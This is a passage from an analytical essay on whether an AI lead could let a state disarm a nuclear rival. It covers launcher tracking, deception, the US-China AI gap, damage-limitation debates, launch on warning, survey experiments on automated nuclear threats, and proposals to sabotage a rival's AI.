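The first is that the data may be wrong. A sensor may be faulty, or the enemy may have planted false information. Lin explains that software has to identify unreliable data before it can use the rest properly, and more data won't necessarily help if the new data could be false too.

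The second concerns computation. Several arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings, and software has to work out which is real. More readings can rule some out, but each new reading also has to be compared with the old ones. In the worst cases, the computation required grows faster than anyone could add computers.

Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks on one pass and 20 on the next. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in the first picture with those in the second. Fast methods can find the best match between two pictures without trying every possibility. But nobody knows a method for matching three or more pictures at once that is both exact and always fast.

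Tracking may still be possible. Lin points out that Geist's result applies to the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. An approximate answer also takes far less computation than a perfect one, and it may be good enough. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he isn't sure he would go as far as Geist. But an approximate answer is less useful for a disarming strike, where missing a few launchers could be disastrous. The defender also has a strong incentive to make the problem as hard as it can.

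Geist also expects AI to make deception more effective. He and Marjory Blumenthal suggested this in *Military Deception* (2019), which asked whether deception might be AI's "killer app". His book describes "fog-of-war machines", combinations of fake radio signals, false radar echoes, AI-generated images and physical objects built to fool image-recognition software. Methods for finding submarines could also help to hide them, because a navy with a good detector can test its decoys against it and keep changing them until the detector fails. The navy also knows its own submarines far better than an enemy does.

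A large AI lead would weaken this argument. Decoys that fool the defender's own detector may not fool the attacker's much better one, and the defender may have no way to find out. Some deception would still work, though. If the defender puts dummy missiles on real launcher trucks, even very good software may find almost no difference to detect.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report that Burdette (2026) contributed to, treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions and advises the US military to look for ways to use AI for deception. The advice covers warfare in general, so it doesn't show that deception would protect nuclear forces.

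### Hidden software and visible hardware

A defender can respond only to a threat it knows about. Winter-Levy thinks this makes improvements in intelligence software especially dangerous. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. If a new AI model suddenly made much better use of them, there would be no new satellites or factory production for China or Russia to notice, and either country might not learn that its launchers had become easier to find.

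Suppose the software takes three months to install, the rival learns of it after two years, and the rival then takes a year to respond. By the formula above, the window would last two years and nine months. The attacker could test part of the system in secret by predicting where a launcher would go and checking the next satellite image. But this test would show only how well the software followed launchers it had already found, not whether it had missed any.

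Software alone is unlikely to be enough for a disarming strike, because it can't supply data that no sensor collected. It would make the most difference against a state already close to vulnerable, such as a small, closely watched country with a few launchers.

Hardware is much harder to hide. Winter-Levy expects rivals to notice if a state fills the ocean with sensors or builds a huge missile defence, and to respond while the work is under way. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise some systems. It might, for instance, violate the Outer Space Treaty by putting nuclear weapons in orbit and claim that they are data centres. But Pimpale accepts that space-based interceptors would be difficult to disguise.

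This is a serious difficulty for the whole plan. Pimpale considers missile defence essential, because a first strike would almost certainly miss some of the rival's weapons. Building the interceptors would therefore give the rival three to five years' notice, enough time to add decoys, warheads and anti-satellite weapons. By the formula, a rival that notices at the start faces a window of vulnerability only if its response takes longer than the attacker's construction. The attacker could still keep its tracking software secret, so the rival might protect itself against the interceptors and overlook the danger to its launchers.

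Windows of vulnerability have opened before. Pimpale writes that the United States was briefly able to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1950s. In 1983 a secret government study found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States didn't attack either time, but neither case shows what a government would do in a severe crisis if it thought its advantage was about to disappear.

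### How large the AI lead is

By late 2026, most estimates put the United States less than a year ahead of China in AI. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November that the leading American laboratories were six to nine months ahead. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. The causes include export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

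Other reports describe a smaller lead. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, write that China appears to be erasing it, and quote the researcher Samm Sacks, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. That figure doesn't necessarily contradict the larger estimates, because if both countries' models score close to the maximum on a test, a gap of 3 per cent could still represent many months of work.

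A lead of nine months is short compared with the two to five years that Pimpale thinks a state would need to turn a large AI lead into the ability to disarm a rival. Such a short lead also makes it harder to reverse the cost-exchange ratio. Suppose AI makes both countries' hardware ten times cheaper over five years, at a steady rate, and China stays nine months behind. Chinese costs would be about 1.4 times what they would be without the delay. A ratio of 10 to 1 against the United States would improve to about 7 to 1. Costs would have to fall tenfold every nine months to bring the two sides level.

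A lead measured in months may understate the American advantage. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing power as China, so with equally good models it could run about seven times as many AI engineers. Pimpale also expects better AI to help its owner improve AI faster. If the amount of engineering that AI could do doubled every six months, a nine-month lead would let the leader do 2.8 times as much as its rival, and if it doubled every two months, about 23 times as much.

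However, a company's lead doesn't automatically give its government the same lead, because the military has to get the models onto classified networks, give them the right data and decide how far to trust them. China also has more industrial capacity, which Pimpale thinks would help it if AI progress took longer. He is very unsure which country would eventually lead.

The estimates above would be of little use in a fast takeoff, in which AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy accepts that such a system might invent methods nobody can now foresee, though it would still have to obey the laws of physics and persuade political leaders to act. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates the danger with a Cold War example. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still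 relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. The technology actually arrived in stages, so each side had time to adapt.

### Which countries could be outrun

The same essay concludes that a large AI lead probably wouldn't let the United States overcome China's deterrent. China has fewer warheads than Russia, but it has its own AI industry, which it could use to build defences and new weapons. These would leave the United States too unsure of success to attack, and China could use the extra time to protect its forces further.

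Russia has far more warheads than China but very little AI industry. Pimpale expects it to rely on freely available models several years behind the best, so an American lead over Russia could be much larger than one over China. But Pimpale doesn't conclude that the United States could safely strike Russia. Pimpale expects Russia to decline gradually as AI makes other economies grow much faster, until it becomes vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union did.

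This would be a different kind of defeat from a disarming strike, and the evidence for it is mixed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and nearly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to make either country do what it wants. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI likewise argues that the winner of a race to build AI more capable than people won't "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives. The Soviet collapse also had causes besides the arms race.

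According to the essay, the remaining nuclear powers are much easier to disarm because they have smaller, less varied arsenals and depend more on other countries. This describes North Korea better than Britain or France. The submarine that Britain keeps at sea is as hard to find as many of Russia's, and Britain's alliances give it access to American AI. Russia could also use an ally's technology. The essay makes an exception for the case in which China supplies Russia with computing power and advanced models, which would shrink the American lead over Russia much faster than Russia could by itself.

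## What an attacker gains if some retaliation survives

Even with a large AI lead, an attacker would probably miss some of its rival's weapons. If AI gives a first-strike advantage only by eliminating retaliation, a strike that missed some would be close to worthless. Strategists have argued since the cold war about how much an attacker gains by reducing retaliation without eliminating it. Some think a few surviving weapons deter an attack about as well as a thousand. Others think it would matter enormously whether a country lost two cities or twenty.

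### Why a few weapons might be enough

According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, the American theorist Kenneth Waltz believed that once no state can confidently disarm another, the relative size of their nuclear forces stops mattering and a minimal deterrent works as well as a maximal one. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained that a state deters by having enough weapons to destroy the other side's cities, which he called "an absolute, not a relative" capability, as quoted in Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*.

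In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis criticised American officials who judged the nuclear balance by asking which country would be better off after a war. In a secret 1972 memorandum, for example, the White House defined a sufficient force as one that would leave the United States in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union. Jervis objected that this ignored what the war was about. Britain and France gained nothing from fighting the Second World War, but they were better off than if they had let Hitler win. After an all-out nuclear war, even the side that had suffered less would wish it had made the concessions needed to avoid fighting.

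McGeorge Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, wrote that any decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of a country's own cities "would be recognized in advance as a catastrophic blunder". Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, apply the same reasoning to current American policy. They argue that a state needs a survivable force that can inflict unacceptable damage, and that anything more signals aggressive intent and invites countermeasures. If they are right, AI that raised the share of Russian weapons an attacker could destroy from 50 to 95 per cent would give the attacker almost nothing.

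### The case for limiting the damage

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that damage limitation has long been US government policy, though it has less support among academics. Lieber and Press argue that the United States seeks the ability to defeat enemy nuclear forces with missile defence, submarine hunting, cyberattacks, and both conventional and nuclear weapons.

Lieber and Press defend this by distinguishing between peace and war. In peacetime, almost anything is better for a weak state than starting a nuclear war with a superpower. But if the superpower is already bombing the weak state's command posts and seizing its territory, the weak state's leaders may expect prison or death. Using a nuclear weapon to force a halt could then look like their best chance. Lieber and Press want the United States to be able to destroy such weapons before their owners use them. They don't call this a solution,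 because many countries could protect their forces much better given enough time and motivation.

Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, show that a person can agree with Bundy and still see value in limiting damage. A leader at peace chooses between attacking, which risks retaliation, and not attacking. A leader who believes a massive nuclear attack may be coming chooses between waiting, which risks suffering a first strike, and attacking, which means definitely suffering weaker retaliation.

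Their example is a Johnson administration document in which the secretary of defense wrote that if a first strike and missile defences could cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter think this was probably wrong, because it is hard to name anything a president would do if it meant 10 million deaths but not if it meant 120 million. But if the war was going to happen anyway, 10 million deaths would clearly be better than 120 million.

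A partial capability might also be useful without a nuclear war. In *The Limits of Damage Limitation* (2017), an exchange of letters about Glaser and Fetter's article, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long draw on Thomas Schelling's idea that a nuclear crisis is a competition in risk-taking. Each step towards war raises the chance of a catastrophe that neither side wants, and the side that can tolerate more risk tends to prevail. Green and Long argue that a state with some chance of surviving an all-out war as a functioning society can tolerate more. The capability doesn't have to be reliable, as long as the rival believes that the state would be more willing to gamble in desperation.

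This is a serious challenge to the SIPRI argument because it implies that AI could give a state an advantage over its rival just by making a disarming strike more plausible. The historical evidence for it is disputed. Matthew Kroenig, who wrote one of the letters, says that no nuclear-armed state has ever used a military threat to try to force a state with a superior nuclear arsenal to do something. Air University reports that a reassessment of earlier statistical models found little evidence that the nuclear balance affects crises or such threats. Preble and Ruiz examine four crises, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and conclude that the leaders involved did not feel that superiority gave them leverage. They also object to drawing general laws from a few very different events. This objection is a good reason to doubt Kroenig's finding, but it also makes the finding of no effect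 less certain.

### Glaser and Fetter's assessment of China

Glaser and Fetter had to decide how much damage was too much before they could judge whether the United States could limit the damage from a Chinese attack. In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set the standard for "assured destruction" at 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Officials estimated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads, but they left out the effects of fire. According to later calculations that included fire, 40 such warheads could kill 20 per cent of Americans.

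Glaser and Fetter used a range instead of one threshold. The upper end is 40 equivalent megatons, a measure that allows for the fact that the area a warhead destroys grows more slowly than its yield. For N warheads with a yield of Y megatons each,

EMT = N × Y^(2/3)

A 300-kiloton warhead counts as about 0.45 equivalent megatons. The lower end is ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities. Hitting the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output.

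In 2016 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, roughly 20 in silos and 25 on mobile launchers. Glaser and Fetter expected an American strike to destroy nearly all the missiles in silos. The mobile missiles would probably survive if China put its forces on alert early in the crisis and operated them well. With 80 per cent reliability, 20 of the 25 would launch successfully. The United States could fire two interceptors at each, and if each interceptor had a 30 per cent chance of success, about half the warheads would get through.

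| Chinese retaliation | Warheads arriving | Equivalent megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, no countermeasures against missile defence | About 10 | 4.5 |
| 2016, countermeasures defeat the interceptors | Up to 20 | 9 |
| Forecast for 2030, with 100 mobile missiles and effective countermeasures | About 80 | 36 |

In 2016, the United States could therefore keep the damage below the upper end of the range but not the lower end. Glaser and Fetter expected it to lose even this ability. Their figures predate most of China's nuclear expansion, so limiting the damage would be harder today unless the United States has become much better at finding mobile launchers.

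Green and Long accused Glaser and Fetter of ending the analysis at a convenient point, after China's countermeasures but before the American response. Glaser and Fetter agreed that the competition would continue and that small satellites would make launchers harder to conceal, but they thought a country as rich and technically advanced as China could probably keep up. A large American lead in AI would weaken that assumption.

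Glaser and Fetter advised the United States to give up damage limitation even if it were possible. They argued that it would add little to deterrence, because the United States could already devastate China in retaliation and had strong conventional forces and allies in the region. It would also be expensive, strain relations with China and give both countries reasons to escalate early in a crisis. War on the Rocks' *Two Myths about Counterforce* likewise recommends that the United States stop targeting nuclear forces, arguing that enough Russian and Chinese weapons would survive to make the effort pointless.

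Kroenig replied that there is no threshold beyond which further damage stops mattering, and that any president would want to save as many Americans as possible. He is right that the harm increases with each warhead. Glaser and Fetter answered that saving lives in a ruined country, amid famine and disease, would still have value, but much less than saving lives today. They also pointed out that preparing to limit damage could make the war more likely. Even if there is no threshold, a capability that cut deaths in an all-out war from 40 million to 30 million would do more harm than good if it made that war more than a third more likely.

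The case against damage limitation is weaker when the adversary has a small arsenal, because limiting damage could then mean losing one city or none. Glaser and Fetter accept that investing in damage limitation can be worthwhile in such cases. *Why Damage Limitation Isn't the Answer to the North Korean Threat*, published in War on the Rocks, disagrees even there.

### Comparing the losses

A simple calculation shows when an imperfect strike could look better than waiting. It comes from Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, written at RAND. Let S be the loss a leader expects from striking first, D the loss from being struck first, and W the cost of waiting if no attack comes. If q is the chance that the rival will strike first, waiting costs an average of (1 − q)W + qD. This equals S when

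q = (S − W) / (D − W)

Ellsberg called this value the critical risk. If the leader thinks the probability of an enemy attack is higher than this, striking first has the lower expected loss.

Losses in the table are in cities, and a country that is struck first would lose 100. S is the chance that any retaliation arrives, multiplied by the number of cities it would destroy. The last column covers a leader who is losing a conventional war and considers defeat as bad as losing four cities.

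| Chance that any retaliation arrives | Cities lost if it does | Expected loss from striking | Critical risk if waiting costs nothing | Critical risk if waiting costs 4 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5% | None: striking looks better anyway |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5% | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 40% | 38% |

In peacetime, a leader who puts the chance of an enemy attack at one in a thousand should reject every strike in the table. In a severe crisis, the same leader might put that chance at 20 per cent. Waiting would then mean losing 20 cities on average, and a strike that was certain to bring retaliation against ten would look better. Even certain retaliation therefore does not always make a first strike irrational.

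The calculation treats ten cities as ten times as bad as one, which Bundy would deny. On a scale where losing 100 cities counts as 100, he might have put one city at 50 and ten at 90. The critical risk for a strike certain to lead to the loss of ten cities would then rise from 10 per cent to 90 per cent. On this scale, an attacker gains little by cutting the number of arriving warheads from 100 to ten, but still gains a lot by cutting the chance that any arrive. Much of the disagreement over damage limitation is about which scale is closer to how leaders think.

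The three quantities also affect one another, because a state that becomes better at striking first gives its rival more reason to strike. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small initial risk. A leader may also have a better option than striking or waiting, such as making a concession. Ellsberg didn't expect his model to give answers, but it does identify what AI would have to change. Nobody can measure q in a real crisis, and a frightened government could easily overestimate the chance that its rival is about to attack.

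### Doubt, taboo and the climate

A leader would also have to believe the estimate of how many weapons would survive, even though nobody can rehearse the strike. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's claim to have located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

Independent checks would help only a little. Suppose spies located ten launchers and the AI had already found all ten. A system that found only 90 per cent of launchers would pass this test 35 per cent of the time. To rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a system that missed one launcher in a hundred, spies would have to locate about 300 launchers and the AI would have to have found every one. The rival might not own that many. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that AI-assisted deception could add to this kind of uncertainty and so make leaders less willing to strike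 first. But the uncertainty would restrain a leader much less in the crisis described above, where even an imperfect strike looked better than waiting.

Moral and political concerns could also discourage a first strike. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars describe a nuclear taboo, a widely shared sense that using one is unacceptable. A leader who broke it by killing millions might lose allies and public support even if no retaliation came. Low-fallout weapons could weaken this restraint, but they would be hard to use against a large arsenal.

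The attack itself could also harm the attacker and its allies. Wind could carry fallout from strikes on Chinese silos towards South Korea and Japan, both American allies. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the climate. Glaser and Fetter cite studies in which the resulting crop losses put a billion people at risk of starvation. An attack on remote silos would probably produce much less smoke, so this danger depends partly on how many cities burn in the attack and the retaliation. Jervis thought the worldwide effects of a nuclear war would be about ten times as great as those of any earlier war, though he did not expect it to wipe out humanity.

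### The American monopoly of 1945–1949

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate such an attack, and didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. Jervis notes that the United States was also unwilling then to risk a war to free Eastern Europe from Soviet control.

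This is good evidence that removing nuclear retaliation is not enough to cause a first strike, though Rickli's argument might suggest it is. But the United States had no more than about 50 bombs for most of this period, and the Soviet army might have retaliated by overrunning much of western Europe. A modern disarming strike would use far more weapons and aim to end the threat within an hour.

The reasons for striking were also weaker then. The Soviet Union could not destroy American cities, so waiting seemed fairly safe. A president who could briefly disarm Russia or China today would, by striking, remove an existing threat to the whole country. That would make success more valuable, but failure would do far more damage than in 1949.

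The American government also knew that it had a nuclear monopoly and soon learned that the monopoly had ended. After the first Soviet test in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air, though some senior officials still doubted the evidence. The Modern War Institute essay points out that no similar test would show when a country had built superintelligent AI. A state might therefore be unsure how large its own AI lead was, which would make a strike harder to justify, or fail to notice a rival's lead, which could leave it unprepared for an attack.

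### What AI could win without a first strike

A state with much better AI might not need to interfere with its rival's nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an essay for Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that if AGI let one country disable another's arsenal, that country could demand tribute or annex territory. They aren't sure AGI could make this possible, partly because nuclear weapons rely on fairly old technology that an attacker can't directly hack.

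Goldstein and Salib expect that even if nuclear deterrence held, the winner of the AGI race could still win wars outside its nuclear-armed rivals' territory. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over Ukraine. By the same reasoning, if China won the race, American nuclear threats could still deter an invasion of the United States but probably not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. AI would then greatly change the balance of power even though both countries could still retaliate.

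The essay also describes how a weaker state could preserve deterrence by threatening to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defences would be useless because the weapons wouldn't be launched. But the threat may be weaker than it sounds, because explosions in a remote place would probably produce far less smoke than burning cities.

A conventional advantage becomes more dangerous to use the more it threatens something a nuclear-armed opponent considers vital. Waltz thought nuclear weapons cancelled out conventional superiority because a losing state could escalate. Lieber and Press's account of desperate leaders also suggests this danger. An AI-equipped army might be able to defeat Russia's quickly, but a rapid advance on Moscow would give Russia its strongest reason to use its nuclear weapons.

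Economic pressure has limits too, as the American experience with Russia and North Korea shows. Winter-Levy argues that contests between nuclear powers depend less on wealth than on which side cares more and will run greater risks. He describes the record of sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks against such states as extremely mixed at best. In Lantis and colleagues' exchange of letters, one critic of Lieber and Press similarly doubted the value of American nuclear primacy if it couldn't stop rivals from building their own nuclear weapons.

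These cases are better evidence about open threats than about covert ones. A government that receives an ultimatum knows whom to resist and can threaten nuclear use in reply. It would find it harder to respond this way to a slow campaign that used AI to steal its technology, divide its politicians and weaken its economy, because no single act would justify a nuclear war. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could create new kinds of competition that bypass nuclear weapons. The victim could still threaten escalation once it believed its survival was at stake, but it would have to recognise the danger while its government could still act.

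## What states do when they doubt their retaliation would survive

A government that fears a disarming strike may act on its fear even if no rival could carry one out. Boulanin ended the 2019 SIPRI volume by warning that a nuclear-armed state could take destabilising steps "based only on the belief" that another state's AI could defeat its retaliation. After three RAND workshops with AI and nuclear experts, Geist and Lohn (2018) similarly concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can do.

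### How a capability that doesn't exist raises the risk of war

Under Ellsberg's formula, a leader who expects to lose ten cities by striking first and 100 by being struck first will prefer to strike once the chance of an enemy attack passes 10 per cent, assuming that waiting does no harm if no attack comes. Even a false report that the enemy's AI can now find mobile launchers might raise the leader's estimate of that chance from 5 to 15 per cent, enough to tip the decision towards striking.

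Such mistakes are easy to make about software. An analyst can count silos in a satellite image and learn a missile's range from its test flights, but can't see how well a program recognises launchers. Experts disagree about what AI could do even when they have no reason to mislead each other. At one of Geist and Lohn's workshops, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on AI-generated fakes, thought states could use such fakes to hide their launchers.

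If a state wrongly believes that a rival's software makes a disarming first strike possible, the rival can't easily correct the mistake. A rival planning such a strike would also deny having the capability, so a denial proves little. The rival may not want to correct the mistake either, since a state that suspects the capability exists may make concessions in a crisis.

Geist and Lohn add that a capability that almost works might be more dangerous than one that already does. They expect the riskiest period to come just after AI makes something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. A rival that thinks a tracking system is a year from working also has a reason to act within the year. These points concern the chance of war, but a state that was attacked would still be worse off if the system worked.

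In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examine AI in conventional weapons and sensors that could threaten nuclear forces. They expect large, varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, but think smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. They also warn that a state that fears losing its nuclear forces could fire first in a crisis, and that a state with better AI could become more willing to attack its adversary's nuclear forces.

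### More warheads, and China's build-up

The simplest response is to build more weapons so that more survive. Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that China is on course to go from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. Suppose an American strike could destroy 95 per cent of 600 warheads, leaving 30. If AI raised the share to 98 per cent, only 12 of the 600 would survive, but an arsenal of 1,500 would still have 30 left.

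China would therefore need two and a half times as many warheads to make up for a three-point improvement in the American strike. The new warheads could also be used in a first strike, so the United States might respond with more warheads or interceptors of its own.

Fear of American technology is probably one of several reasons for China's nuclear build-up, and AI is only part of that fear. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that both China and Russia seemed to believe the United States was trying to use AI against their nuclear forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer say that China's expansion is probably due in part to concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous.

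China also had older worries, largely unrelated to AI, about accurate American warheads and missile defences. But these worries don't explain the timing of its build-up very well, because China had lived for decades with the doubts Wu described about its retaliation without expanding its arsenal on a comparable scale. Growing wealth, worsening relations with the United States, and a wish for status or more leverage over Taiwan could help explain why it acted when it did. Researchers found the new silo fields in satellite images in 2021, so China decided to build them before the most recent advances in AI.

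The choice of silos doesn't settle whether AI prompted the build-up. A government that expected AI to expose its mobile launchers might want silos, because better tracking wouldn't make them more vulnerable. But a state concerned only with the survival of its nuclear forces might have spent more on submarines. AI may affect how far the build-up goes, but it is unlikely to have started it.

### Higher alert and launch on warning

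A state can also prepare its weapons to fire sooner. China and India usually store their warheads apart from their launchers, which slows a launch and gives leaders time to discover a mistake. A state that mounts its warheads on missiles in advance gives up some of that time.

A state can go further and plan to launch on warning, firing during an attack instead of waiting for it to end. Geist and Lohn see Russia's Sarmat, a large silo-based missile, as a step in this direction. Russia once planned to scrap its large silo missiles and rely more on mobile ones. Geist and Lohn think it changed course because it feared the United States would learn to find its mobile launchers, and that it now intends to launch on warning. Podvig, by contrast, thinks Russia plans mainly to absorb a strike before retaliating. Russia could be preparing for both. A large missile with many warheads also makes a crisis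 more dangerous, because it is well suited to a first strike and a tempting target for one.

The main danger of launch on warning is a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missile launches that had not happened. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 but reported a malfunction.

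A leader who fears an attack is more likely to believe a false alarm. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack but also gives a convincing false alarm on one day in 10,000. In peacetime, a leader might put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million, so an alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a crisis, the same leader might put the chance of an attack that day at one in 100, and the same alarm would seem about 99 per cent likely to be real. AI could make warning systems more accurate, but a leader who overestimates a rival's ability to disarm the country will still be too ready to believe an alarm.

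### Dispersal and delegated authority

States can disperse their forces by sending launchers into the field, submarines to sea and bombers to other airfields, which gives an attacker more places to search. Dispersal can also look like preparation for an attack. The rival may feel it has to strike before the forces spread out, especially if AI lets it notice the first vehicles leaving their garages. Regular peacetime patrols are less alarming because they involve no sudden change, and Britain already keeps a submarine at sea for this reason. But patrols are expensive, and repeated movements give a rival more data to train its software on.

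If a state fears that an attack will kill its leaders, it can let officers launch without them. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Delegation reduces what an attacker gains by destroying the capital, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. If each of ten commanders had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding during a crisis that the government was gone, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be almost 10 per cent. Requiring two officers to agree would reduce this risk, but it would also give an attacker another way to stop the launch.

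### Why fear makes risky automation attractive

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that the states most worried about their second-strike capability will be the most willing to accept risky automation. A secure state gains little from a faster or more autonomous system and is exposed to its faults, but an insecure state may think it would lose its weapons without one. It might automate its early warning to respond faster, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can stay out longer, let missiles choose some of their targets, or automate part of the launch process.

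Automated systems can fail in unfamiliar situations, and an enemy might hack or deceive them. Human supervision doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air defences in Iraq had the final say over whether to fire, but they trusted their automated systems and shot down two friendly aircraft. A government that fears a coup may have another reason to automate, because a small, loyal group could then control the whole arsenal.

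Some of the evidence fits this argument. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared an attack on its leaders, and Geist and Lohn see Russia's Poseidon torpedo as a response to American missile defences and counterforce weapons. The United States, whose submarines are much more secure, has said it sees no role for uncrewed bombers in delivering nuclear weapons. But most of these examples come from one country, and the Soviet Union reportedly rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter even when it was most afraid. Fear may make leaders more interested in automation without overcoming their reluctance to give up control.

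### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

States might also automate their nuclear weapons to make threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would destroy the country that made it, but a computer could be programmed to carry it out anyway.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain. They asked people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Everyone first read a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear use, then one of two versions in which Vladimir Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear attack. In one, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

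The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, and about half read each version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, than those who read that Putin kept control. In the automated group, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent in the other group.

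The second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and used weaker wording, which left out the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament read all three versions.

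| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated | Significant difference between the two nuclear threats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% | No |
| Opposition to defying the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% | No |

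The MPs thought the automated threat was about as likely to lead to nuclear use as the one Putin controlled, but they were slightly less willing to defy it. On another measure, automation reduced support for defying the threat by about nine percentage points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought the public would more easily forgive them for backing down. Their later article reports that automation made threats more credible and people more willing to back down. It doesn't separate the MPs from the public, though only the public found the automated threats more credible.

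A survey can show how people react to a carefully worded threat, but not what a prime minister would do with real lives at stake. Very few MPs will ever take part in a nuclear decision. The MPs were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, perhaps nobody outside Russia would know whether it was on, or whether Putin could switch it off. The experiments tested the people receiving the threat, so they don't show whether a leader would be willing to make it. The results are a reason to take the temptation seriously, but weak evidence that the threat would work on a government.

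### Sabotaging a rival's AI

A frightened state could also try to stop its rival's AI before it becomes a threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on this, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that no major power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage from AI. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, by covertly disrupting the training of a model or physically damaging data centres.

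Sabotage could shorten a window of vulnerability. If an attacker needs three years to build a new system, and the defender notices after one year and needs five more to respond, the window lasts three years. Sabotage that delayed the attacker by a year would cut the window to two years. The defender would have to delay the attacker by three years to close it.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is also sceptical. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that each side has to see how far the other has got, which is harder than the proposal assumes. A state that underestimated its rival would act too late, while one that overestimated it might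 bomb a data centre that posed no threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states would be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this temptation into deterrence. They may be right about the temptation, but the comparison with mutual assured destruction is weak in one important way. A state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait to check whether the attack is real, while one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, which gives it a reason to move early on doubtful evidence. The rival might then retaliate against what it sees as an unprovoked attack.

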